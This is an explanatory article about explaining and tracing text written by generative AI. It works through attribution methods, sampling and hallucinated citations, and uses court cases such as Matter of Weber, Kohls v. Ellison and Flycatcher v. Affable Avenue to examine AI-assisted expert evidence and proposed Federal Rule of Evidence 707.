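# Explaining and tracing the output of generative AI in expert work

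## What it takes to explain and trace a generated text

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code in response to a request. It produces text with a language model, a program that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from a large body of training text. Lawyers, doctors, accountants and researchers now use these models to draft work that they then sign. People often ask for an explanation of a generated text when they need a trace of it, or the other way round. Explaining the text means giving reasons why it reads as it does, or why anyone should accept it. Tracing it means following it back to its inputs: the version of the model, the question and instructions, any documents that a search supplied, the tools the model called and the data it learned from.

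### How a model writes a sentence

Given a request, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, writes the probability of a whole answer as a product with one factor per token. For a prompt $q$ and an answer of only three tokens, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, that comes to:

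$$P(w_1, w_2, w_3 \mid q) = P(w_1 \mid q) \cdot P(w_2 \mid q, w_1) \cdot P(w_3 \mid q, w_1, w_2)$$

The probability of each token depends on the prompt and on everything already written, so each token the model outputs becomes an input to all the tokens after it. The model usually picks each token partly by chance. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of "The sun rises in the", which a model may finish with "east" on one run and with "west", "morning" or "bread" on another.

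The probabilities come from the model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm takes a passage of text, compares the model's prediction for the next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. It repeats this for each passage, adjusting the same weights whether the text is a bank's web page or a detective novel, and keeps no record of how much each passage changed each weight. A model can sometimes reproduce a training passage word for word, but even then the passage comes without a label identifying its source.

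It would help if each fact were stored in an identifiable place inside the model, but the evidence for that is poor. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, covers experiments on the neurons that earlier researchers had supposed hold most of a model's knowledge. The experimenters could remove most of those neurons without changing the predictions much. They also compared two ways of explaining a prediction, one by tracing it to training examples and the other by tracing it to neurons, and got different explanations.

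Asking the model for a source does not produce one either. In *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology* (2026), the experimenters told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, to support each specialised term it proposed with a scientific source and a sentence quoted from it. They could not find any of the quoted sentences anywhere. When a model writes a reference from its weights, it generates the reference by the same procedure as the claim.

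### Answers written from retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program first searches a collection, such as a firm's files, a legal database or the web. It copies the passages it finds into the context, which is all the text the model receives for that answer, and instructs the model to answer from them. Because the passages exist as text when the model writes its answer, the system can log which search ran, what it returned and what went into the context.

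In Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026), Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan describe two ways to produce references. Anthropic's Claude splits the source material into chunks with unique identifiers and cites the identifiers, and an optional feature copies quotations into the answer verbatim. The Pleias-RAG models generate the quotation along with the answer, so it is not guaranteed to match the original exactly. The people who build the product decide whether the user sees any references. Hardinges and Bejan mention a study in which more than 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models had no attribution. *Visible Reasoning* (2026) argues that many platforms already record what their systems do but lack a way to turn those records into evidence that a user can read.

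Even a complete log records only what was available to the model. The model's weights influence every token, with or without retrieval, and a model may have the right passage in its context and still write a sentence from what it learned in training.

### Four questions about one sentence

Suppose a compliance lawyer at an American bank asks a model about loan refusals and it answers, "A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and never has to give more than four." She wants to put the sentence in the bank's manual. She can ask what supports it, which part of the context produced it, which training data produced it, and what reasoning led the model to it.

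A source supports a statement if a reader of the source would accept that the statement follows from it. The lawyer can check the sentence against *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency for consumer credit. The comment supports the first half of the sentence, since a creditor must disclose the principal reasons. It does not fully support the second half, because the regulation sets no number. The CFPB adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, but it also forbids a lender that used a scoring system from leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. The lawyer can learn all this by reading the comment, without knowing anything about the model.

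Worledge, Shen and colleagues call this corroborative attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023). Their test takes a stretch of output and a source, and returns 1 if the source corroborates the output and 0 if it does not. "Corroborate" can mean an exact match, a valid paraphrase or logical entailment. The choice matters here because the words "principal reasons" would pass an exact-match test against the CFPB's comment, but the claim about four fails on entailment. The source need not have been in the training data, and the result would be the same if another model or a trainee had written the same sentence.

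Worledge and colleagues contrast this with contributive attribution, which looks for a source that caused the output. The test is to remove the source and see what changes. They define it for training data, but the same logic applies to the context. Suppose the RAG system had retrieved two passages, the CFPB's comment and a page about the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Under that act, a lender that relied on a credit score must disclose up to four key factors behind the score, or five in some cases. The lawyer may well suspect that the limit of four came from that page. She can delete the passage and run the question again, preferably several times, because the answer also varies by chance. If the limit disappears, the passage probably mattered. If it stays, she has learned little, since the model's weights may supply the same rule.

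In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested whether attribution methods can tell which passages a model has already been trained on. They trained three open models further on a known set of documents, then gave them questions with six passages each, three from those documents and three from documents outside that training. They adapted four attribution methods to sort the passages into the two groups. The best method got 52% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Their explanation is that the methods work by removing text from the context, which does not remove what the model has learned, so a passage that fully supports the answer can score close to zero.

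A model's internal activity does seem to differ depending on whether an answer comes from the context or the weights. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, examined this activity in three models as each began its answer, and found that the two kinds of answer were distinguishable from the middle layers onward. But they built their examples so that each answer came from only one source, which is easier than the case where both contain the same rule. Their method also needs access to the model's internals, which the lawyer doesn't have if she uses a commercial product.

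For training data, the counterfactual compares the model trained on the full data $D$ with a model trained on $D \setminus s$, the same data without one source $s$. Worledge and colleagues illustrate this with the diameter of the moon, which the model trained on $D$ gives as 3,475 kilometers. If the model trained without $s$ answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the claim has changed, so $s$ contributed. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the claim is the same in other units, so $s$ did not contribute.

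The definition gives an awkward result for the loan sentence. Law-firm newsletters, bank websites and textbooks presumably all carry some version of the rule about four reasons. Removing any one of them would most likely leave the sentence unchanged, so by this test no single source contributed, although together they must have. The test would also require retraining the model without the source in question, which nobody does with a large model to check a single newsletter. When the introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) appeared, there was no straightforward, computationally feasible way to link a generated passage to particular training documents. Researchers now estimate such links with influence functions and other methods, but Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, considers this realistic only for open models with documented training data.

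The last part to explain is the reasoning. Many models write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text, before or alongside the answer. For the loan sentence, the trace might read, "The regulation requires the principal reasons, and the official comment mentions four, so four is the limit." The lawyer could catch the mistake in the trace, which treats a remark about what helps applicants as a legal limit. This is useful to her even if the trace doesn't describe the computation that produced the sentence. Only experiments on the model could settle whether it does.

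A footnote is the usual answer to questions like hers, but it may not serve every purpose of a citation. Silvello points out that citation in scholarly work has at least three functions: verification (readers can check the claim), credit (the people who did the work are acknowledged) and provenance (readers can see where the information came from). Suppose the lawyer corrects the sentence and cites the CFPB's comment. Readers can now verify the claim, but if the wording came from a law firm's newsletter, the footnote is wrong about provenance and the newsletter's author gets no credit. Silvello finds that work on citation by language models has dealt almost entirely with verification, and with documents much more than with data. Training datasets are, in Silvello's phrase, "lost to citation", but retrieved sources are still available when the model writes its answer, so they are the place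 to start. Even a successful trace into the training data may not help with credit because, as Creative Commons notes, the examples it finds are unlikely to have their authors' names attached.

### Why scores on input features say little about a page of prose

The bank has a much easier time explaining its own refusals. A credit-scoring system gives points for each of a fixed list of named factors and compares the total with a pass mark. The CFPB describes one acceptable way to choose which reasons to disclose. The lender compares the refused applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants who finished at or just above the pass mark, then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. The notice can then list a reason such as "length of residence". An explanation can also name a change that would have reversed the decision. *Prompt-Counterfactual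 Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) gives an example from earlier work on credit, in which that change was a loan amount $16,000 lower.

They then list the problems that arise when the output is text. The output is a whole document, so there is no single decision to reverse. The input has word order and grammar, which methods built for unordered lists of factors ignore. The result also depends on whether one replaces a removed word with a blank, a synonym or nothing. And the same prompt may produce different outputs when run twice, so a change after an edit proves little by itself. They propose adding a classifier that checks each output for one property, such as toxicity, and then asking which words in the prompt make that property more probable. This works for questions about a single property. The lawyer could use it to learn which words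 in her prompt make a ceiling of four more likely to appear, but she would still not know whether the law contains such a ceiling.

Nguyen adds that writing token by token makes a text harder to trace, because each new token depends partly on those the model has already written. For example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". A method that scores every available token for its effect on "noir" will give much of the credit to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict the next one, even though the meaning comes from "black". In a test of one open model on 120 questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total score and the user's question 25%. The question's low share does not mean that it hardly mattered.

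The same misreading can cause harm in practice. Nguyen describes a person who finds an invented fact in a summary, runs such a method, sees that most of the score falls on the summary's own preceding words, and concludes that the source document played no part. To test that conclusion, they would have to hold the earlier words fixed and score only the document. The scores are usable if whoever reports them also specifies which output they explain, what was held fixed and which inputs could receive a score. A heat map over the text doesn't provide these details by itself.

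### Grounds that a professional can give

Carson and colleagues ask what would happen if a human expert said nothing when asked how they had reached a decision. They concede that experts mostly cannot describe their own thought processes either. People expect an expert to give grounds that make sense to a non-expert, such as similar cases or known outcomes, and expect a profession to hold the expert to account. Carson and colleagues also cite an objection from a 2024 paper by Ross that the demand for transparency holds AI to a double standard, since people rightly accept advice from doctors whose thinking they cannot follow. That objection seems fair against those who insist on seeing inside the model. It has less force against a request for grounds, because a doctor can give grounds when a patient asks, and can lose a licence over bad ones.

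American medical regulation has a similar provision. Software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, its makers intend clinicians to be able to independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they rely primarily on their own judgment. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends that the software or its labelling identify the underlying sources, for example a clinical guideline with its date or version. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not qualify for the exemption, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review.

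*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) argues that explaining and tracing a generated text takes more than a list of sources. Users must be able to tell whether a source supports the specific claim, understand why the system selected it, and challenge the output when something is wrong. The system should also indicate the limits of its competence and take users' own knowledge seriously. The framework does not yet include a way to measure these principles.

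The lawyer can meet the standard for her one sentence by reading the CFPB's comment, replacing the claim about four with what the comment supports, and citing the comment with the date. She may never find out where the model's version came from, but if a bank examiner later questions the manual, she can show the comment and defend her reading of it.

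## The expert witness who checked damages figures with Copilot

An expert witness has to defend a report under oath while the other side's lawyer asks where each figure came from. Charles Ranson testified as one in 2024, in a dispute over a family trust in Saratoga County, New York. He said he had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that runs on a language model. Schopf's judgment in *Matter of Weber* (2024) describes what happened when the court asked him about it.

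### Three answers to one question

The trust owned a house on Cat Island in the Bahamas, which the trustee, Susan Weber, sold in 2022 for $485,000. Her nephew Owen, the beneficiary, argued that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money, and Ranson calculated what the delay had cost him. Ranson assumed that a sale in 2004 would have left $250,000 and that the trustee would then have put this sum into the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund. The claimed loss depended on how much the fund would have grown.

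Ranson could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, name the sources it had relied on, or explain how it arrives at an answer. Nobody testified on whether its calculations allowed for fund fees or tax. So the court asked Copilot, on a court computer, what $250,000 in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on January 31, 2021, and then repeated the question on two other computers.

| Court computer | Copilot's answer | Equivalent growth per year |
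|---|---|---|
| First | $949,070.97 | 8.65% |
| Second | $948,209.63 | 8.64% |
| Third | a little more than $951,000 | 8.66% |

The last column shows the constant yearly growth that would turn $250,000 into each answer. The first answer also differed from Ranson's own figure. Judge Jonathan Schopf conceded that the variations were not large, but he thought any variation called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence.

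The usual way to do this calculation is to multiply the starting sum by the fund's return in each successive period:

$$V = 250{,}000 \times (1 + r_1)(1 + r_2)\cdots(1 + r_n)$$

Anyone who starts from the same list of returns gets the same $V$ on any computer, and an opponent who disagrees can point to the return that looks wrong. A language model that answers directly samples the digits instead, in a weighted random draw. Suppose the model has written "$94" and gives the next digit a raw score $z$ of 2.0 for "9" and 1.3 for "8". The software turns the scores into probabilities:

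$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. If these two digits are the only candidates, "9" has a 67% chance at $T = 1$, 80% at $T = 0.5$ and 99.9% at $T = 0.1$. Drawing an "8" would also change the odds for every later digit. A temperature near zero removes most of the variation, though rounding in the servers' arithmetic can still change the result when two candidates are almost equally likely. Consumer chatbots rarely show users this setting.

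Copilot can search the web, so in addition to any variation from sampling, it may have found slightly different returns each time. A difference of 0.02 percentage points in yearly growth accounts for the entire spread in the table, so one website rounding a figure differently would be enough to produce it. The court had no record it could use to distinguish between these explanations.

### What the court's test could not recover

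The court had to guess at the question, because nobody knew what Ranson had asked Copilot. He might have used another end date, asked for growth after fees, or pasted in a table of returns. Even if all three machines had matched his figure to the cent, Schopf would have learned only that one possible wording produced it. A saved chat would have shown what Ranson asked and what Copilot answered. A spreadsheet listing each return and its source would have been better, because the other side could have checked it without using Copilot.

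Close agreement between answers doesn't make them right, either. The three figures are within about 0.3% of one another, but if Copilot ignored the fund's fees every time, they are all too high.

Repeating a query also gets harder over time. Microsoft can change the model, the hidden instructions or the search tool behind Copilot without changing the product's name. Ranson dated his report May 28, 2024, and Schopf issued his judgment on October 10, so the court may have tested a different system from the one Ranson used. Developers can often request a fixed, dated version of a model, but the provider may well retire it before a lawsuit ends.

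Ranson's use of Copilot did not decide the case. Schopf found that Owen Weber had not proved any breach of duty, which made a damages figure unnecessary, and he rejected Ranson's calculations for reasons that did not depend on Copilot. Ranson calculated damages from the end of 2004, more than three years before the trust had control of the house, and left out the $485,000 from the actual sale. He also testified that the industry's standard analysis would have meant going through about 216 investment statements, and that he had not done it because it cost too much. Even if Copilot had got the multiplication right, the report would still have been wrong, because checking the arithmetic does not test the starting date or the starting sum.

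Copilot's statements about its own reliability deserve less weight than Schopf gave them. When the court asked Copilot whether it was reliable, it answered "[y]ou bet" and suggested a second opinion. When asked about use in court, it recommended that experts verify its figures. Schopf read these replies as a sign that the developers recognize the need for human supervision. That may well be true, but a chatbot generates statements about itself the same way it generates everything else, so the replies are poor evidence for or against its accuracy.

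Under the *Frye* test, New York courts admit scientific evidence only if experts in the relevant field generally accept the method. Ranson insisted that his field accepts the use of Copilot for drafting expert reports, but he could not name a publication that supported this. Schopf contrasted his testimony with *People v. Wakefield* (2022), in which New York's highest court accepted DNA-analysis software after a full hearing where experts had explained its formulas and pointed to peer-reviewed articles. He then held that lawyers must disclose the use of AI before they introduce AI-generated evidence, and that such evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing. This duty might not have covered Ranson, who used Copilot to check figures, because Schopf wrote it for AI-generated evidence and defined AI-assisted material as a separate category.

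### An expert on misinformation

Three months later, a federal judge dealt with an expert who could explain in detail how he had used a chatbot. The case, *Kohls v. Ellison* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, challenged a state law against election deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video). To defend the law, Minnesota's attorney general filed a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies communication and social media. Hancock had drafted it with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Two of the academic articles he cited did not exist, and he had named the wrong authors for a third. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge scolds state over AI errors in 'deepfakes' lawsuit* (2025), Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, established that one of the two, "Deepfakes and the Illusion of Authenticity", did not exist.

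Hancock explained to the court how the citations had got into his draft and said he stood by every point in the declaration, including those that rested on the invented articles. Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the mistake was innocent and did not dispute that he was qualified, but she excluded the declaration. She reasoned that he had signed it under penalty of perjury, and a court has to be able to trust statements signed under that penalty. She was troubled that he normally runs the citations in his academic articles through reference software and had not done so here. She wrote that citing invented sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She cited earlier sanctions against lawyers for invented citations and saw no reason to treat an expert more leniently.

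Hancock's conclusions may well have been correct, but a judge who has not studied the psychology of deepfakes can check an expert's claim mainly by looking at the evidence behind it. Without the articles, the court would have had to take his word for those points, and the invented citations had damaged his credibility.

The case was at the preliminary-injunction stage, where a court decides quickly whether to block a law while the lawsuit continues. Provinzino applied a standard of competence, personal knowledge and credibility, which is looser than the federal test for expert evidence. She did not rule that a report drafted with AI fails the federal test. She admitted a declaration on the same subject by another professor, Jevin West. She also suggested that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and what they did to verify the result.

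### A chatbot's figure under Rule 702

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs whether expert testimony is admitted at a federal trial. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* lists its four requirements, which are that the testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. The party calling the expert must show that each requirement is more likely than not met, a burden the rule has stated explicitly only since 2023. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of how much weight to give the testimony, rather than whether to admit it.

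*Weber* was a state case, but its facts show which requirements for expert testimony are hard to meet with a chatbot's figure. Helpfulness is the easiest to meet, at least when there are damages to calculate. The requirement of sufficient facts is harder, because Ranson could not identify the returns that Copilot had used. An expert who uploads the fund's published returns can at least produce that file, but would still need to compare the answer with it, because the file may have had no effect on the answer.

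To judge whether the method is reliable, someone has to know how often it gives the right answer. The court's three runs measured only consistency. To measure accuracy, Ranson could have asked Copilot about fifty past periods whose correct values he already knew, and counted the errors. Chatbots are much better at this work now than in 2024, so a new test would probably go well, but the court would need a result for the version that the expert used. A simpler solution is to have the chatbot write a short program for the calculation. The expert can then hand it over, and the two sides can argue about the dates and the returns.

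Using a model reliably depends largely on the prompt. In a recent Texas case over an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston, one prompt from an expert for the manufacturer 3M began "Show how 3M is 0% at fault", according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. Even if a model is good at analyzing industrial safety, a prompt like this dictates its conclusion.

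Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes how the prompt came out. The day before the expert's deposition (sworn questioning before trial), 3M's side handed over 14,000 pages. The plaintiffs' lawyers noticed a five-page document among them that pointed to ChatGPT, and during the deposition the expert produced about 350 pages of chat history, which no judge had ordered him to do. At trial the lawyers told the jury that AI had written 90% of the report. The jury awarded $61.5 million and put 30% of the fault on 3M, but the verdict doesn't show how much the prompts contributed. The expert had the complete record that Ranson lacked, and it helped the other side, so experts have an unfortunate reason to keep fewer records.

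### Orders to disclose an expert's prompts

In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a federal pollution case in Connecticut, the parties disputed whether an expert had to hand over her AI prompts. The foundation's expert was Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science. Her team used GPT-4o on a private server to filter Shell's internal documents for relevance, according to Mondaq's *Magistrate Judge Orders Production Of AI Prompts Used By Expert Witness*. She disclosed the use of AI and some search terms in her report, but Shell also wanted the prompts.

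On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (2026) reproduces much of his order. He held that an opponent may inquire into an expert's methodology, and that the way Oreskes narrowed down the documents was part of hers. The foundation had argued that she used only search terms, all of which it had already produced. Farrish didn't accept this, because her research assistant had referred to "prompts" in a sworn declaration. He also rejected the argument that prompts were "notes", which the two sides had agreed not to demand from each other.

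There is a reasonable case against the order. Mondaq's *Court Orders Disclosure Of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* compares prompts to keyword searches, or to an expert's messages to a research assistant, and warns that any AI-assisted step in preparing a report could now be open to inspection. But the comparison with keyword searches seems weak. A search for "sea level" finds every document that contains those words and gives the same results when repeated. A language model that judges relevance may leave out a document for reasons that nobody can see, including the expert, who never reads that document. The prompt doesn't reveal those reasons, but without it Shell could not tell what the model had been asked to find.

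John Donovan's *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling* (2026), which he drafted with help from ChatGPT, reports that District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order on November 20, 2026. As Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) notes, Oliver treated the prompts as part of the basis for the expert's opinions, but her team had kept no complete record of them. The foundation therefore cannot disclose any prompts that were not saved. The order does not decide whether Oreskes's conclusions are right.

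Opponents who suspect AI use need better evidence than writing style. In *Taction Technology v. Apple*, Apple argued that an expert had used AI because her corrected report contained more em dashes, but the court called the argument "unimpressive", according to Scarinci Hollenbeck. As of October 2026, only a handful of courts had ruled on experts' prompts and related AI material, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

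### Proposed Rule 707

All these experts could at least be questioned about their methods. Rule 702 does less to restrict AI output that a party offers without an expert. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026) that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

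The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reprints the version released for public comment in August 2025. That version covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence coming from a witness. A court could admit such evidence only if it met all four parts of Rule 702. The output of "simple scientific instruments" was exempt.

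Supporters of the rule thought that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Furman names the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association among them. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often functions like expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

The Justice Department opposed it in a 13-page letter, arguing that existing rules already cover such evidence, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That fits *Weber* and *Kohls*, where judges dealt with AI-assisted experts without a new rule. But it doesn't resolve Bellin's example, because the officer is not testifying as an expert.

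Other objections concerned the drafting. The American Association for Justice feared that "machine-generated" would cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) shared the committee's aim of keeping out "junk data" but thought that the phrase did not suit that aim and that the exemption for simple instruments would cause confusion. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) warned that federal courts could be left with an outdated rule for years and that states would copy it. Some commenters also worried about the price of technical experts, which large companies can afford more easily than injured workers can.

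The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence", lists the four requirements itself and requires a party to give notice. An expert must ordinarily explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a court may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note advises judges to consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Ranson's use of Copilot would have done badly on all of these points.

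The note also advises that when nobody can explain a system's results, the court should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. This seems a sensible approach to language models, since people can measure an error rate without understanding the weights. The note is less convincing when it attributes the difficulty of explaining results to a machine that has "developed the ability to program itself", since ordinary training is enough to cause it.

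The committee put the new draft before outside experts in Boston on October 15 instead of sending it out for comment. According to Baker Botts, the panelists had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Even if the committee revives Rule 707, the rule could not take effect before December 2029.

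Ontario may act sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent the province's attorney general draft rules that would also apply to AI output in an expert's report, which Rule 707 leaves to Rule 702. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that parties would have to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. An expert who used a commercial chatbot could hand over the prompts, if they still existed, but would know little about how the company trained the model.

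## Court filings and an official report that cited sources which do not exist

On April 21, 2026, Ravinder Dhillon, a senior prosecutor in England, decided to continue the prosecution of a boy accused of raping his sister when he was 11 and she was seven. In the written record of her decision, she made three citations to a Court of Appeal case that does not exist, "CPS – R v J [2024] EWCA Crim 3529". Jeff Hancock's declaration in *Kohls* also cited sources that do not exist, but in Dhillon's decision the invented case was among the reasons for putting a child on trial.

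### The prosecutor's precedent

Dhillon works for the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales. A chief crown prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later, according to EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026). The boy, acting through his mother, asked the High Court to overturn it. Five days before the hearing, Dhillon said in a witness statement that the citation was an error and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision. That is at least plausible, because *R v JTB* confirmed that Parliament had abolished the defence that a child under 14 did not know their act was seriously wrong.

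The boy's lawyers replied that the legal propositions she had taken from *R v J* were not in *JTB* either, and were wrong in law. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) quotes the judgment, [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), in which the judges called Dhillon's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it did not affect the outcome. The boy's barrister had accepted that the real question was whether the propositions were wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance, and that several were uncontroversial. The judges had already rejected her criticisms of the others, so they dismissed the challenge.

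This makes sense for propositions of law, because judges can work out the law themselves, and a correct proposition remains correct even if the case cited for it does not exist. But the judges had to do the research that the prosecutor should have done in April, and they did it only because the boy's family had gone to court.

The judgment does not mention AI. According to EconoTimes, which relies on *The Guardian*, the reference may have come from an AI summary on a page of search results. The CPS itself told the newspaper only that the mistake happened while someone was researching the law online. AI seems the most likely source, but nobody can now confirm this unless Dhillon saved the page, for the same reason that nobody could reconstruct Charles Ranson's question to Copilot.

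The CPS had made a similar mistake shortly before. Rowe, in *CPS caught citing 'non-existent' cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says*, describes two extradition appeals in which the CPS cited two non-existent authorities in one document and then repeated them in another. In a March 2026 letter, the CPS accepted that AI was the likely origin. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* records that the CPS told the judge the "operative cause" was a human failure to verify. The CPS also reviewed 78 other cases linked to the same lawyer, found no concerns and thought a repeat unlikely. Dhillon wrote her record within weeks of that letter, and a review of one lawyer's past work could hardly have shown how another lawyer would use a search engine.

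English judges punish lawyers for citing invented cases even when the legal argument is right. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), lawyers for a homeless man cited five such cases. Prospect's *The use of artificial intelligence in courts* (2025) quotes the judge as calling one of their submissions "wholly logical, reasonable and fair in law", although the case cited for it did not exist. He still made the lawyers personally liable for some of the costs.

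### Fourteen fake cases and three AI checks

Affable Avenue, an American company, lost its entire defence over citations like these. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued Affable and other sellers for trademark infringement in New York. In June 2025 Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claim. It cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to check his new draft. Judge Failla describes these events in her opinion of February 5, 2026, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*.

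The court then ordered Feldman to explain himself. His reply attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known 2023 case in which lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented, but the words came from a law firm's article about *Mata*. A few weeks later, with a hearing on his conduct approaching, he submitted a new brief that cited another non-existent case.

At the hearing Feldman testified he had found cases through Google and then put the first brief through three rounds of AI review: vLex, a legal research service with AI features, then a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then "AI to check again". He admitted he had never fully checked the citations himself. He said he had no time to visit a law library, where he could have used the main legal databases. He suggested that the automated checks had introduced the errors, but Failla found this incoherent and concluded that he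 had used AI to generate the false citations and then failed to verify them.

Feldman's account is therefore poor evidence of how well those products work. If the three reviews did happen, they either left the fake cases in the brief or added some, and he filed it without finding out which. Failla pointed out that Feldman would have broken the rules even if his story were entirely true, because a lawyer has to read the cases he cites.

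The judge entered default judgment against Affable, which means that it lost without a ruling on its defence, and left the amount of damages for later. She imposed this extreme penalty because Affable's lawyer, Feldman, had carried on after repeated warnings. American courts generally hold clients to what their lawyers do. On October 9 she also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's work in exposing the citations. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that she had taken 10% off the fees, mainly because Feldman practises alone and has limited means.

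### How a model produces a well-formed citation to nothing

In his last brief, Feldman cited a case against the cable company Comcast called *Himmelstein*. He gave the citation as "908 F.3d 49" and attributed the case to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in 2018. The citation refers to page 49 of volume 908 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, but that page belongs to an unrelated criminal appeal from a different court.

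American court documents cite cases by volume, reporter and page so often that a model learns the format thoroughly. After "908 F.3d" it almost always writes a number. The correct number depends on the case, and most cases appear in few documents. Suppose the training data cites a case only once or twice, and the model gives the most likely page number a probability of 3%, with the other 97% spread over hundreds of alternatives. The software still picks a number, and the finished citation looks exactly like a memorized one because the text doesn't show how low the probability was.

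Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a rough minimum for this kind of error. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Page numbers in law reports have similarly little pattern. The paper also argues that later training has done little to discourage guessing, because most benchmarks score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero.

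The names follow patterns too. English courts often replace a child's name with initials, so a name like "R v J" would be normal for a case with a child defendant and would not make a reader suspicious.

### Why a model's check of its own citations is weak evidence

A model without a search tool can only answer whether a case is real by predicting more text from the same weights that produced the citation. In *Mata*, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real, and it answered yes. When the court demanded copies of the opinions, the lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also generated. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, notes in his database *AI Hallucination Cases* that these texts contained further bogus citations.

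Repeating the check helps only if the checks fail on different citations. Let $f$ be the share of citations that are fake and $m$ the chance that a check misses a fake one. Assume for simplicity that every check passes all the real ones. If the checks are independent, the chance that a citation is fake after passing $k$ of them is:

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{passed } k) = \frac{f\,m^k}{f\,m^k + (1 - f)}$$

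In Feldman's brief, $f$ was 14/60, or 23%. If each check missed half of the fakes (an invented rate), a citation that passed one check would still have a 13% chance of being fake, and one that passed three independent checks would have a 4% chance. If every check missed the same fakes, the chance would stay at 13% however many checks he ran. Checks by one model are likely to share many of their errors, and different models may share some too, since they learn from much of the same text.

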